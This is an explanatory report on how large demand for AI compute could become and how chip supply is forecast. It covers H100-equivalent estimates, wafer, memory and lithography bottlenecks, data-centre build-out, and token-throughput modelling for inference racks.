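# How Large Demand for AI Compute Could Become, and What That Uncertainty Does to Chip Forecasts

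## Ten or a hundred times what: units, prices and dates

AI compute is the calculating capacity of accelerators, the chips built for artificial intelligence. Developers use it for training and inference. Training produces a model by running very large amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word document is roughly 2,000 tokens. The chips do calculations for every token the model reads or writes. Nvidia's GPUs are the most common accelerators; Google has its own design, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium.

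Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, buy most AI accelerators. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, own very little hardware and rent from the cloud companies. "Demand" therefore covers a chain of purchases. A subscriber or a business pays a developer for tokens, the developer pays a cloud company for computing time, and the cloud company pays Nvidia or another supplier for chips.

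These purchases can grow at different rates, which is one reason "ten times today's demand" or "a hundred times" is ambiguous by itself. A forecast needs to give the multiple a unit, a price and a date, and to say whether it refers to a year's sales or to all the chips installed.

### The stock today and who uses it

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a plain count of chips is of little use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI work, by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Real performance can differ from these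 peak speeds. Most of the database's estimates also have a 90% range whose upper end is about twice the lower end.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take time to install, fewer were running, about 16 million if the lag is one quarter and 12 million if it is two. A later figure from Epoch AI puts world capacity at 20.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026, about what a one-quarter lag would imply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

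The meaning of "ten times today's compute" depends heavily on the date, because the stock is growing fast. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The stock tripled in 2025, so some 13 million of the 20 million H100e in place at the end of that year came from that year's sales. If sales grow 2.5 times again in 2026, they would add about 33 million and bring the total to around 53 million by the end of the year. On that extrapolation, ten times the stock of December 2026 would be about 530 million H100e, compared with 200 million for ten times the stock of December 2025.

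The best-known AI developers use less of this than one might suppose. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, covering research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
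| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the world's running compute if 16 million were in operation and about half if only 12 million were. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, but the likely users include smaller language-model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, makers of image, video and robotics systems, and the recommender systems that pick posts and ads on sites like Instagram. OpenAI used about half of its own compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve its users. If the same split held in December, roughly 5 to 7% of the world's running AI compute was serving OpenAI's roughly one billion customers.

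A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI describes a scenario where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years, by which time their compute has grown 32-fold and the world's 16-fold. Within five years they would have around 80% of the world's compute, and from then on they could grow little faster than chip production allowed. Forecasts that treat the recent growth of these two companies as the growth of world demand will therefore be far too high.

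### The unit

Demand for AI is measured in tokens, H100e, gigawatts or dollars, and the conversion rates between them keep changing. For example, Amazon took delivery of about as many Trainium2 chips in the third quarter of 2025 as Nvidia sold B300s, according to the sales data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Third quarter of 2025 | Trainium2 | B300 | B300 relative to Trainium2 |
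|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 575,000 | 541,000 | 0.9 |
| H100e | 388,000 | 1,367,000 | 3.5 |
| Rated chip power | 290 MW | 760 MW | 2.6 |
| Cost | $2.3 billion | $23.3 billion | 10 |

Much of the gap in dollars is profit. Amazon gets its own chips at close to cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) says Nvidia's B200 probably costs only about $6,000 to produce, while the sales data list it at $37,000. If hyperscalers moved a large part of their orders to their own chips, spending on accelerators could fall while the amount of compute rose.

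The units also grow at different rates. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a rise of nine or ten times. Over the same two years, OpenAI's compute in H100e rose 17 times by Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more work per watt. Spending trails compute by more than power does. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure (their spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) grew about 70% in 2025, while the world installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024. Tokens can grow faster than any of these. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that chips with 2.6 times as much total 8-bit compute could do 4.6 times as much inference for AI agents.

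Figures in gigawatts can also mislead, because a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the accelerators inside it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts. A reader has to know whether that figure covers only the accelerators or the whole data centre before comparing it with a power station's output.

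### A year's sales and the installed stock

A chip forecast is usually about a flow, the number of accelerators that companies will buy in a given year. Users draw on the stock, all the accelerators in place. The two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales, a flow, but described the result as 3.3-fold annual growth in "computing capacity" since 2022, which sounds like the stock.

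While sales grow at a steady rate, the confusion does little harm, because the stock ends up growing at about the same rate. It does a lot of harm when growth changes. The extrapolated figures above put sales at 33 million H100e in 2026 and the stock at 53 million at the end of that year. Suppose users want 50% more compute in 2027, which by most standards would be a booming market. They would need about 27 million more H100e, leaving aside the replacement of old chips, so chip sales would fall by a fifth. If sales instead stayed flat at 33 million a year, the stock would still grow by more than 60% in 2027. Sales for Nvidia and its suppliers depend on how fast users' needs are growing, and a modest error about that growth becomes a large error about sales.

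### The price

A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers would take at each possible price, so an estimate of demand for tokens has to specify a price, such as ten dollars per million or one dollar. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand "at current prices" is somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

Demand can rise because the price falls or because buyers want more at the same price. Suppose a law firm could have a model check a batch of old contracts, which would take a million tokens, and the check is worth $4 to the firm. At $10 per million tokens, the firm does not buy the check. If the price falls to $2, it does, though neither the model nor the firm's needs have changed. Economists call this a movement along the demand curve. If the price instead stays at $10 but the model improves enough to catch mistakes worth $15, the firm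 also buys, but this time the demand curve itself has shifted.

The difference has a large effect on chip spending. If prices stay constant, a developer that sells ten times as many tokens brings in ten times the revenue. But if the increase comes wholly from cutting the price to a tenth, revenue stays the same and the developer has nothing extra to spend on accelerators. How many more tokens buyers actually take when the price falls depends on the price elasticity of demand.

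Records of past use usually mix the effect of lower prices with the effect of better models, because tokens get cheaper and models get better in the same months. Sometimes the two can be separated. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting an accelerator rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, even as the world's total compute kept growing. Buyers would have taken less at the higher price if the demand curve for rented compute hadn't changed, but they took more, so the curve must have shifted outwards.

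### The date

A multiple without a date is compatible with almost any rate of growth. At a constant rate, the time needed to reach a multiple is the logarithm of the multiple divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every year therefore grows tenfold in 1 ÷ 0.301, or about 3.3 years. Growing a hundredfold takes twice as long, at any constant rate, because it means growing tenfold twice.

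| Growth per year | Years to 10x | Years to 100x | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8 |
| 2.5x | 2.5 | 5.0 | 16 |
| 3.4x | 1.9 | 3.8 | 39 |
| 10x | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1,000 |

The slowest of these rates is a round number for comparison. The others have some basis in recent data. The 2.5x rate is the growth of quarterly chip sales, 3.4x is Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a model of fixed size, and 10x is roughly how fast counts of processed tokens rose in the year to spring 2026. A hundredfold rise from December 2026 would take until the end of 2028 at the fastest rate and until the summer of 2033 at the slowest.

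Tenfold and hundredfold growth look less different in kind when expressed as annual rates. Over three years, tenfold growth means that demand multiplies by 2.2 each year, and hundredfold growth means that it multiplies by 4.6. Over five years, the annual multiples are 1.6 and 2.5, and chip sales are already growing at the higher rate.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, has the world's stock of AI compute growing 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. Readers can check this tenfold rise because the forecast gives a unit and a date and specifies stock rather than sales. The starting point now looks too high, since Epoch AI's figures imply just under 7 million H100e sold by the end of 2024, but the growth rate looks too low. If sales keep to their recent trend, the stock will still pass 100 million during 2027.

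### Demand against supply

That forecast is about production, which forecasters can estimate by counting factories, memory and packaging lines. They have much less evidence to work from when they forecast demand. Epoch AI calls future demand for tokens "tough to estimate", because it depends on what models will be able to do and how quickly people adopt them, and describes supply as "much more concrete". Even the estimate of current token demand runs from 200 million to 4 billion a second, a factor of twenty, while estimates of chip sales mostly span a factor of two.

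It takes a further argument to show that uncertainty about demand outweighs uncertainty about supply in AI chip forecasts. Companies cannot buy more chips in a year than factories make, and they will not buy more than they want at the going price, so the lower limit determines sales. If factories can make at most three times this year's output next year, sales will be the same whether buyers want ten times as much or a hundred. A wide range for demand makes a chip forecast less certain only if part of that range lies below what the industry can make.

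## How chip supply is forecast from factories, memory and packaging

An accelerator begins as part of a silicon wafer, a disc 300 millimetres across. A chip factory, or fab, prints dozens of copies of a circuit on the wafer using lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto it. The fab then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A packaging plant mounts the working dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that feeds data to the chip. The finished accelerator needs a place in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run it.

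Forecasters estimate how much each of these stages can handle and divide it by what one accelerator needs. Because an accelerator needs all of the inputs, the scarcest one sets output. The number of accelerators that can enter service in a year is the smallest of:

- wafers × accelerators per wafer
- HBM output ÷ HBM per accelerator
- packaging capacity
- new data-centre power ÷ power per accelerator

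If there are enough wafers for ten million accelerators but enough memory for only seven million, the industry can make seven million, and another wafer fab would not raise that number.

Much of the public detail comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres. Its founder, Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, gives the inputs for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin, the generation of GPUs that Nvidia launched in 2026:

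| Input | Amount per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers | 55,000 |
| 5-nanometre wafers | 6,000 |
| Memory (DRAM) wafers | 170,000 |
| EUV exposures | about 2 million |
| EUV machines, working for a year | 3.5 |

"3-nanometre" and "5-nanometre" are names for generations of manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for newer ones. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and HBM is a stack of DRAM dies. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the most advanced kind, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for it.

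The last two rows are calculated from the others. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million exposures, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 exposures a year. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up.

### From wafers to accelerators

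The Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips for phones as well as for all the main accelerator families. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) calculates how many accelerators TSMC could make if weak phone sales freed some of its wafers. Smartphone companies were due to take 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, so freeing a quarter of them would leave about 109,000 for accelerators.

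The largest die that a lithography machine can print measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. A wafer has 82 times that area, but rectangular dies leave unused space at its round edge, so only about 60 whole ones fit. Each Rubin GPU contains two large dies, so based on geometry alone, a wafer would yield about 30 GPUs, or 3.3 million in all.

Chiam and colleagues put the number at only 0.7 million, or 6.4 per wafer. Some dies are defective, and a Rubin system also uses 3-nanometre silicon for its CPUs and the switches that connect the GPUs. These probably account for much of the difference, but a forecaster who knew only the size of the die would have been wrong by a factor of almost five.

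The lower number does agree with Patel's table. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 109,000 wafers would supply about two gigawatts, or about 2.8 kilowatts of data-centre power for each of the 0.7 million GPUs. That is plausible because Nvidia's earlier B300 is rated at 1.4 kilowatts, or about 2.8 including the rest of the data centre. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lower number and the table both come from SemiAnalysis.

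The GPUs also need memory. AMD (2026) says its MI455X accelerator has 432 gigabytes of HBM and that a rack of them has 50% more HBM than Nvidia's Rubin rack. Both racks hold 72 accelerators, so a Rubin must have 288 gigabytes. The extra 0.7 million Rubins would need about 200 million gigabytes, or 1.6 billion gigabits. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply total HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026, so memory companies would have to supply almost 5% more. If they could supply only 2% more, TSMC's customers would get about 300,000 extra Rubins, and more than half of the freed wafers could not be used to make them.

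The result also depends on whose chips TSMC makes. The same 109,000 wafers would be enough for 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7s. That is about 3.5 million H100e, or roughly a tenth of what the recent trend implies for all chip sales in 2026.

### The limits in 2026

The supply of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers was one of the tightest limits on AI chip production in 2026, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main accelerators to that process at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI chips, including the CPUs and network chips that go with accelerators, would take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its lines at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC could not install more machines because it had run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where they stand.

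TSMC's customers gave a similar account. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei recalled asking cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity. They told him they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. In October, TSMC forecast that supply would be even tighter in 2027, according to a Korean report on its third-quarter earnings call 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

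AI companies have so far got many of their extra wafers from makers of phones and PCs, but that source is running out. Once AI has 86% of 3-nanometre output, taking the rest would increase its supply of those wafers by only about a sixth.

Memory is the other tight limit. A gigabit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM, and HBM4, the version in Rubin, uses nearly four times as much. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, HBM makes up about 9% of memory demand in bits but would take roughly a quarter of the wafers. Accelerator designers can't easily go back to ordinary DRAM, because one HBM4 stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, around twenty times what DDR5, the current standard memory, can move through the same length of chip edge.

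A slump in phone and PC sales would free some memory capacity for HBM, but a wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. If shipments of consumer devices fell by a quarter, the memory they no longer needed would equal nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand in bits, but the same wafers would yield only enough HBM to meet 20 to 27% of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expected a smaller fall of 10 to 15%, which they thought memory companies had already built into their plans. The companies also had less reason than before to switch production to HBM, because ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable.

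Each new accelerator also tends to carry more memory. Rubin has 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell GPUs, so the same supply of HBM is enough for a third fewer GPUs. Forecasting accelerator supply from HBM output therefore also requires an estimate of how much memory each accelerator will carry.

Industry executives expect the memory shortage to last. EconoTimes' *AMD Projects 2027 Server Revenue Doubling as Memory Could Limit Growth* (2026) quotes AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, saying that some memory suppliers expect shortages through 2030. Antonio Neri, head of the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, expects them to last until at least the second half of 2028. These predictions depend on demand as much as supply, since a shortage would end sooner if buyers wanted less memory. Memory suppliers also benefit when customers fear a long shortage and sign long contracts.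 An industry-wide shortage need not stop every company from growing. AMD says it has secured enough memory and packaging for its server revenue to double in 2027 and its AI GPU business to grow even faster.

Packaging was a major bottleneck a few years ago but is less of one now. TSMC's main packaging method, CoWoS, puts the dies and the HBM side by side on a shared base. TSMC has passed some of this work to other packaging companies, and Google and Amazon have begun using a rival method from Intel. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build more CoWoS capacity than its supply of 3-nanometre wafers can fill.

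### Lead times

The stages take very different lengths of time to expand:

| Stage | Lead time |
|---|---|
| New manufacturing process, from development to high volume | 5–7 years |
| New logic fab | 2–3 years to build, then 1–2 years to reach full output |
| New memory fab | about 2 years to build |
| Delivery of some memory components | over 40 weeks |
| Data-centre building | under a year, 8 months at the fastest |
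| Electricity for data centres | planned 5–6 years ahead by some cloud companies |

Wei gave the figures for logic fabs on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and Patel gave those for memory fabs and data-centre buildings. Packaging lines are much simpler than fabs, and Patel says they are among the parts of the supply chain that can grow faster. After building an EUV machine, ASML needs many months to take it apart, fly it to the customer and put it together again.

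These delays make supply one or two years ahead fairly predictable. Any large logic fab that will add to output in 2027 or 2028 is already built or under construction, and TSMC has announced the dates. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call, lists four 3-nanometre fabs: one in Taiwan due in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, another in Taiwan in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan sometime in 2028. TSMC can also increase output slightly by converting older lines. According to Patel, when Google asked for extra wafers in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026.

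Memory is similar. The large memory companies lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, and they started again only after prices rose sharply. Patel therefore expects no significant new memory fabs until late 2027 or 2028, however much buyers are willing to pay.

Supply four years ahead is much harder to forecast. A fab that TSMC approves in early 2027 will open in 2029 or 2030 and reach full output between 2030 and 2032. Much of the supply for the end of the decade therefore depends on decisions companies have yet to make. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief declined to give an analyst a three-year figure for capital expenditure. Wei had just announced another $100 billion for Arizona, but when the analyst asked about the schedule, Wei said it would "depend on the market situation".

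TSMC's spending plans can change within a year. It raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion by July. In October the company considered it too early to give a figure for 2027. Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion for that year and UBS $90 billion, while the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion.

Longer-range forecasts have changed more. The energy research firm BNEF raised its 2035 projection for US data-centre power from about 78 gigawatts in April 2025 to 106 in December and 194 in July 2026 (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*).

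### Lithography later in the decade

Patel thinks ASML's EUV machines will become the main constraint on chip production in 2028 or 2029, once companies have had time to build more cleanrooms. Chip companies had 250 to 300 of these machines at the start of 2026. ASML can make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the world's total to about 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines could make chips for 200 gigawatts of new data centres every year if they made nothing else.

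ASML would find it hard to build machines much faster. Each one needs about 18 very precise mirrors, which the German company Carl Zeiss makes in small numbers with a small, highly specialised workforce. The whole supply chain includes more than ten thousand suppliers. But Patel also says that ASML and Zeiss haven't really tried to expand on the scale AI developers want, because they don't expect that much demand. His figure of 100 machines a year is therefore partly a prediction about how much they will choose to expand.

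The 200-gigawatt estimate could also be too low. Patel leaves out improvements in the machines, although he expects ASML to raise the power of their light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, which would let them expose wafers faster. Memory companies hope to build DRAM cells in many layers by about the end of the decade, which would give them more bits from each exposure. Patel is less hopeful about going back to older processes that need little or no EUV. A large model runs on many chips at once. If the chips are less capable, it needs more of them and loses more time and power moving data between them.

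Even without these improvements, if phones, PCs and other products used half of the lithography machines, the other half could make enough chips for 100 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he wants a gigawatt a week, or 52 a year, for his company alone. If several developers want that much and can pay for it, lithography will limit chip sales in 2030.

### How much data-centre capacity in 2027?

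Forecasters disagree about data-centre construction even one year ahead. In October 2026, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecast that builders would add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, about as much as the whole world had built up to 2024. It was a reply to the investor Brad Gerstner of Altimeter, who had called an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 gigawatts too aggressive and said his hunch was that about 25 was more likely.

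SemiAnalysis has the better evidence. It tracks individual building sites and counted more than 24 gigawatts due in 2027 at just 40 campuses, all in an advanced stage of construction and most more than half finished. Several hundred other sites were also well advanced, and customers had signed almost $1 trillion of binding leases in 2026. Gerstner would be right only if most of those other sites slipped into 2028 or many of the 40 large campuses were late.

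Delays on that scale are possible, because a finished building still needs power and equipment. *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces a post in which Musk predicted that in 2027 companies will make about 15 gigawatts of AI compute that they cannot switch on that year because of shortages of transformers, wiring and cooling. He called the figure a consensus estimate but did not name a source. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's view that power grids are a tighter bottleneck than chips.

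Data-centre companies can bypass the grid by generating electricity on site, mostly from gas. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect well over half of new US data centres to do so from 2028. TSMC has sent staff to check American building sites and their power supply, and said in October that the results were good.

At the ratio in the wafer example, the difference between 25 and 50 gigawatts is about 9 million Rubin GPUs. Chipmakers may not be able to supply enough chips to fill 50 gigawatts. With Rubins alone, that would take 2.75 million 3-nanometre wafers, while Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that TSMC made between 1.1 and 2.2 million in 2026 for all its customers. Some of the new data centres will hold chips made on other processes, such as Blackwells, and TSMC's output is growing. Still, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues themselves suggest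 that memory and logic chips could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028, the opposite of Musk's prediction that chips will be ready before there are buildings to put them in.

The effect on chip supply depends on whose estimate of data center construction is right. Suppose chipmakers can make enough chips in 2027 to fill 35 gigawatts of data centers. The same number of accelerators will be in service whether builders finish 40 gigawatts or 50, but if they finish only 25, more than a quarter of the year's new chips will have nowhere to run.

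## How many tokens the world's chips can produce

Demand forecasts are often in tokens and supply forecasts in chips, so comparing them requires an estimate of how many tokens a chip can produce. Epoch AI made such an estimate for the whole world in May 2026. It assumed that every Blackwell rack Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 was running the same language model, Kimi K2.6, and calculated how many tokens the racks could produce per second. Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, each with 72 GPUs, for a total of 3.4 million GPUs.

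Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the most capable model that anyone could download at the time. Its design is public, unlike those of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It has a trillion weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

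A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. The chips can process all the prompt's tokens at once, and they store some intermediate results for each token in the "KV cache", which saves the model from reprocessing the whole prompt whenever it refers back to it. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

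In both stages the chips have to do calculations, and they also have to move the weights and the cache between HBM and the circuits that calculate. They can do both at once, so Epoch AI assumes that a stage takes as long as the slower of the two:

- time for a stage = the larger of calculation time and data-movement time
- calculation time = operations needed ÷ operations per second
- data-movement time = bytes to move ÷ memory bandwidth

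The number of operations for each token has two parts:

- operations with the weights = 2 × active weights
- attention operations = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition. Attention is the step where the model compares a token with the earlier tokens in its context. It repeats the comparison in many "heads" and "layers", and d_k and d_v are the lengths of the lists of numbers it compares and combines, respectively. Only the attention part grows with context length.

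For example, a GB200 rack might serve requests with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Reading one prompt, a step called prefill, takes 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or 512 trillion, operations with the weights. At the rack's peak speed of 720 quadrillion operations a second in the 4-bit arithmetic used for these calculations, that takes 0.7 milliseconds. Attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. The rack's memory can move 576 terabytes a second, so loading the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, but the rack loads them only once for all users. Each user's cache is only about 280 megabytes and adds almost nothing to the loading time. With 100 users, prefill needs 100 milliseconds of calculation and less than 1 millisecond of data movement, so calculation sets the time.

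Decode, by contrast, spends more time moving data than calculating. The rack reloads the weights for every new token, which takes 868 milliseconds over an answer of 1,000 tokens. It also reads each user's cache for every token, which adds 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole answer. The calculations take at most 0.5 milliseconds per user over the same answer. (Epoch AI gives 0.3 in one place and 0.5 in another; the figures below use 0.5.) With 100 users, decode needs about 918 milliseconds of data movement and no more than 50 milliseconds of calculation.

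Kimi's designers reduced data movement by compressing the cache. The compression makes the model do three or four times as many attention calculations during decode, but the chips have spare computing capacity at that stage.

### Serving many users at once

Loading the weights takes as long for one user as for five hundred, so operators serve users in batches. They also overlap the stages. While the rack writes one batch's answers, its spare calculating capacity can start on the next batch's prompts, a method called chunked prefill. The time for a whole batch is then the larger of all its calculation and all its data movement. For a batch of B users with 8,000-token prompts:

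- time per batch = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds
- rack output = 1,000 × B ÷ time per batch

| Users at once | Time per batch (seconds) | Rack output (tokens per second) | Speed for each user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 374,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 1.3 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 667,000 | 330 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 | 667,000 | 35 |

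Up to about 870 users, total output rises quickly as users are added, because the rack loads the weights once for all of them. Beyond that point, calculation is the limit, so adding users doesn't raise total output and each user waits longer. The last row shows the slowest service Epoch AI allows, 35 tokens a second, which is close to the speed of several commercial models in spring 2026.

Tests on real hardware show a similar trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, from a benchmark that the industry group MLCommons published in November. With five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 a second, about sixty times as many, but only 32 per user. A company that promises its customers fast answers therefore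 needs many more chips to produce the same number of tokens.

Operators can also save time with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Each correct guess saves loading the weights once. This roughly triples decoding speed for a given batch and raises a rack's total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, but it helps only while data movement limits speed. With speculative decoding included and attention modeled in more detail, Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack produces 610,000 to 640,000 tokens a second.

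### Checking the estimate against real runs

Real racks never reach their peak speeds. Epoch AI therefore compared its formulas with 111 test runs from InferenceX, a public collection of speed tests by SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design as K2.6. Epoch AI then chose the three corrections that best fitted the results:

| Correction | Best fit |
|---|---|
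| Share of peak calculating speed achieved | 65% |
| Share of peak memory bandwidth achieved | 30% |
| Fixed delay for each token | 5 milliseconds |

The 30% looks low, but it also covers the time that chips spend sending data to one another, which the formulas leave out.

These corrections lower the estimate for a GB200 rack to 400,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 27,000 racks would produce 10.8 billion tokens a second. GB300 racks calculate 50% faster, so 21,000 would produce about 12.6 billion. The total is about 23 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to 20 billion.

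The rack figure is less certain than you might expect from the number of test runs. Before the corrections, the formulas overestimated the speeds in those runs by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller in runs with higher output, and a full rack has very high output, so a smaller correction is reasonable for the rack. But even the largest Kimi runs used much less hardware than a full 72-GPU rack, so Epoch AI had to extrapolate to the case that matters most for its total.

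### The effect of context length

Epoch AI repeated the calculation for longer prompts, always with 1,000 tokens of output. The last two columns here follow from its results:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Tokens read and written per second | GPUs needed to write 10 billion tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 1.7 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 5.7 million |
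| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 68 million |

The same chips produce forty times as many tokens with the shortest prompts as with the longest. A prompt of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 8,000, so it takes 16 times as many operations with the weights. It takes 256 times as many attention operations, because there are 16 times as many tokens and the model compares each with 16 times as many others.

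A forecast of 10 billion output tokens a second could thus mean 1.7 million GPUs or 68 million, so it is almost useless for estimating chip demand without an assumption about the kind of work. Epoch AI's estimate of current demand, 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, has the same problem. The world's chips could easily meet that demand at 8,000 tokens, but at 128,000 most of the range exceeds their capacity.

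The mix of work matters too, since a small share of requests with long prompts can take up most of the hardware. If a tenth of all output tokens came from requests with 128,000-token prompts and the rest from requests with 8,000-token prompts, total output would fall from 20 billion tokens a second to about 4 billion, because the long requests would occupy four fifths of the racks.

Anyone converting a forecast from tokens into chips also has to know whether the total includes prompts. Much of the fortyfold gap arises because a long request involves more reading for each token written. If a forecast counts tokens read as well as written, the gap between the shortest and longest prompts is less than threefold.

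The 8,000-token case is close to average use. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, the average request has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000 tokens of input, so for a typical coding agent the gap is closer to threefold than fortyfold. Epoch AI had only anecdotal evidence for the longest case, though coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand tokens.

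All three cases assume that the rack processes each prompt from the beginning, which is usually unnecessary with coding agents. An agent calls the model again at every step, sending the same conversation with a little added at the end, so the operator can reuse the cache from the previous step. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans, and that the agents were mostly rereading earlier text. In AgentX, a SemiAnalysis test that imitates long coding sessions, over 95% of the input is already in the cache.

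If a rack has to process only the last 5% of a 128,000-token prompt, its operations with the weights fall to 5% of those needed for the whole prompt. Attention operations fall to about 10%, because later tokens attend to more text. The estimate of 500 million tokens a second is therefore probably several times too low for agents of this kind.

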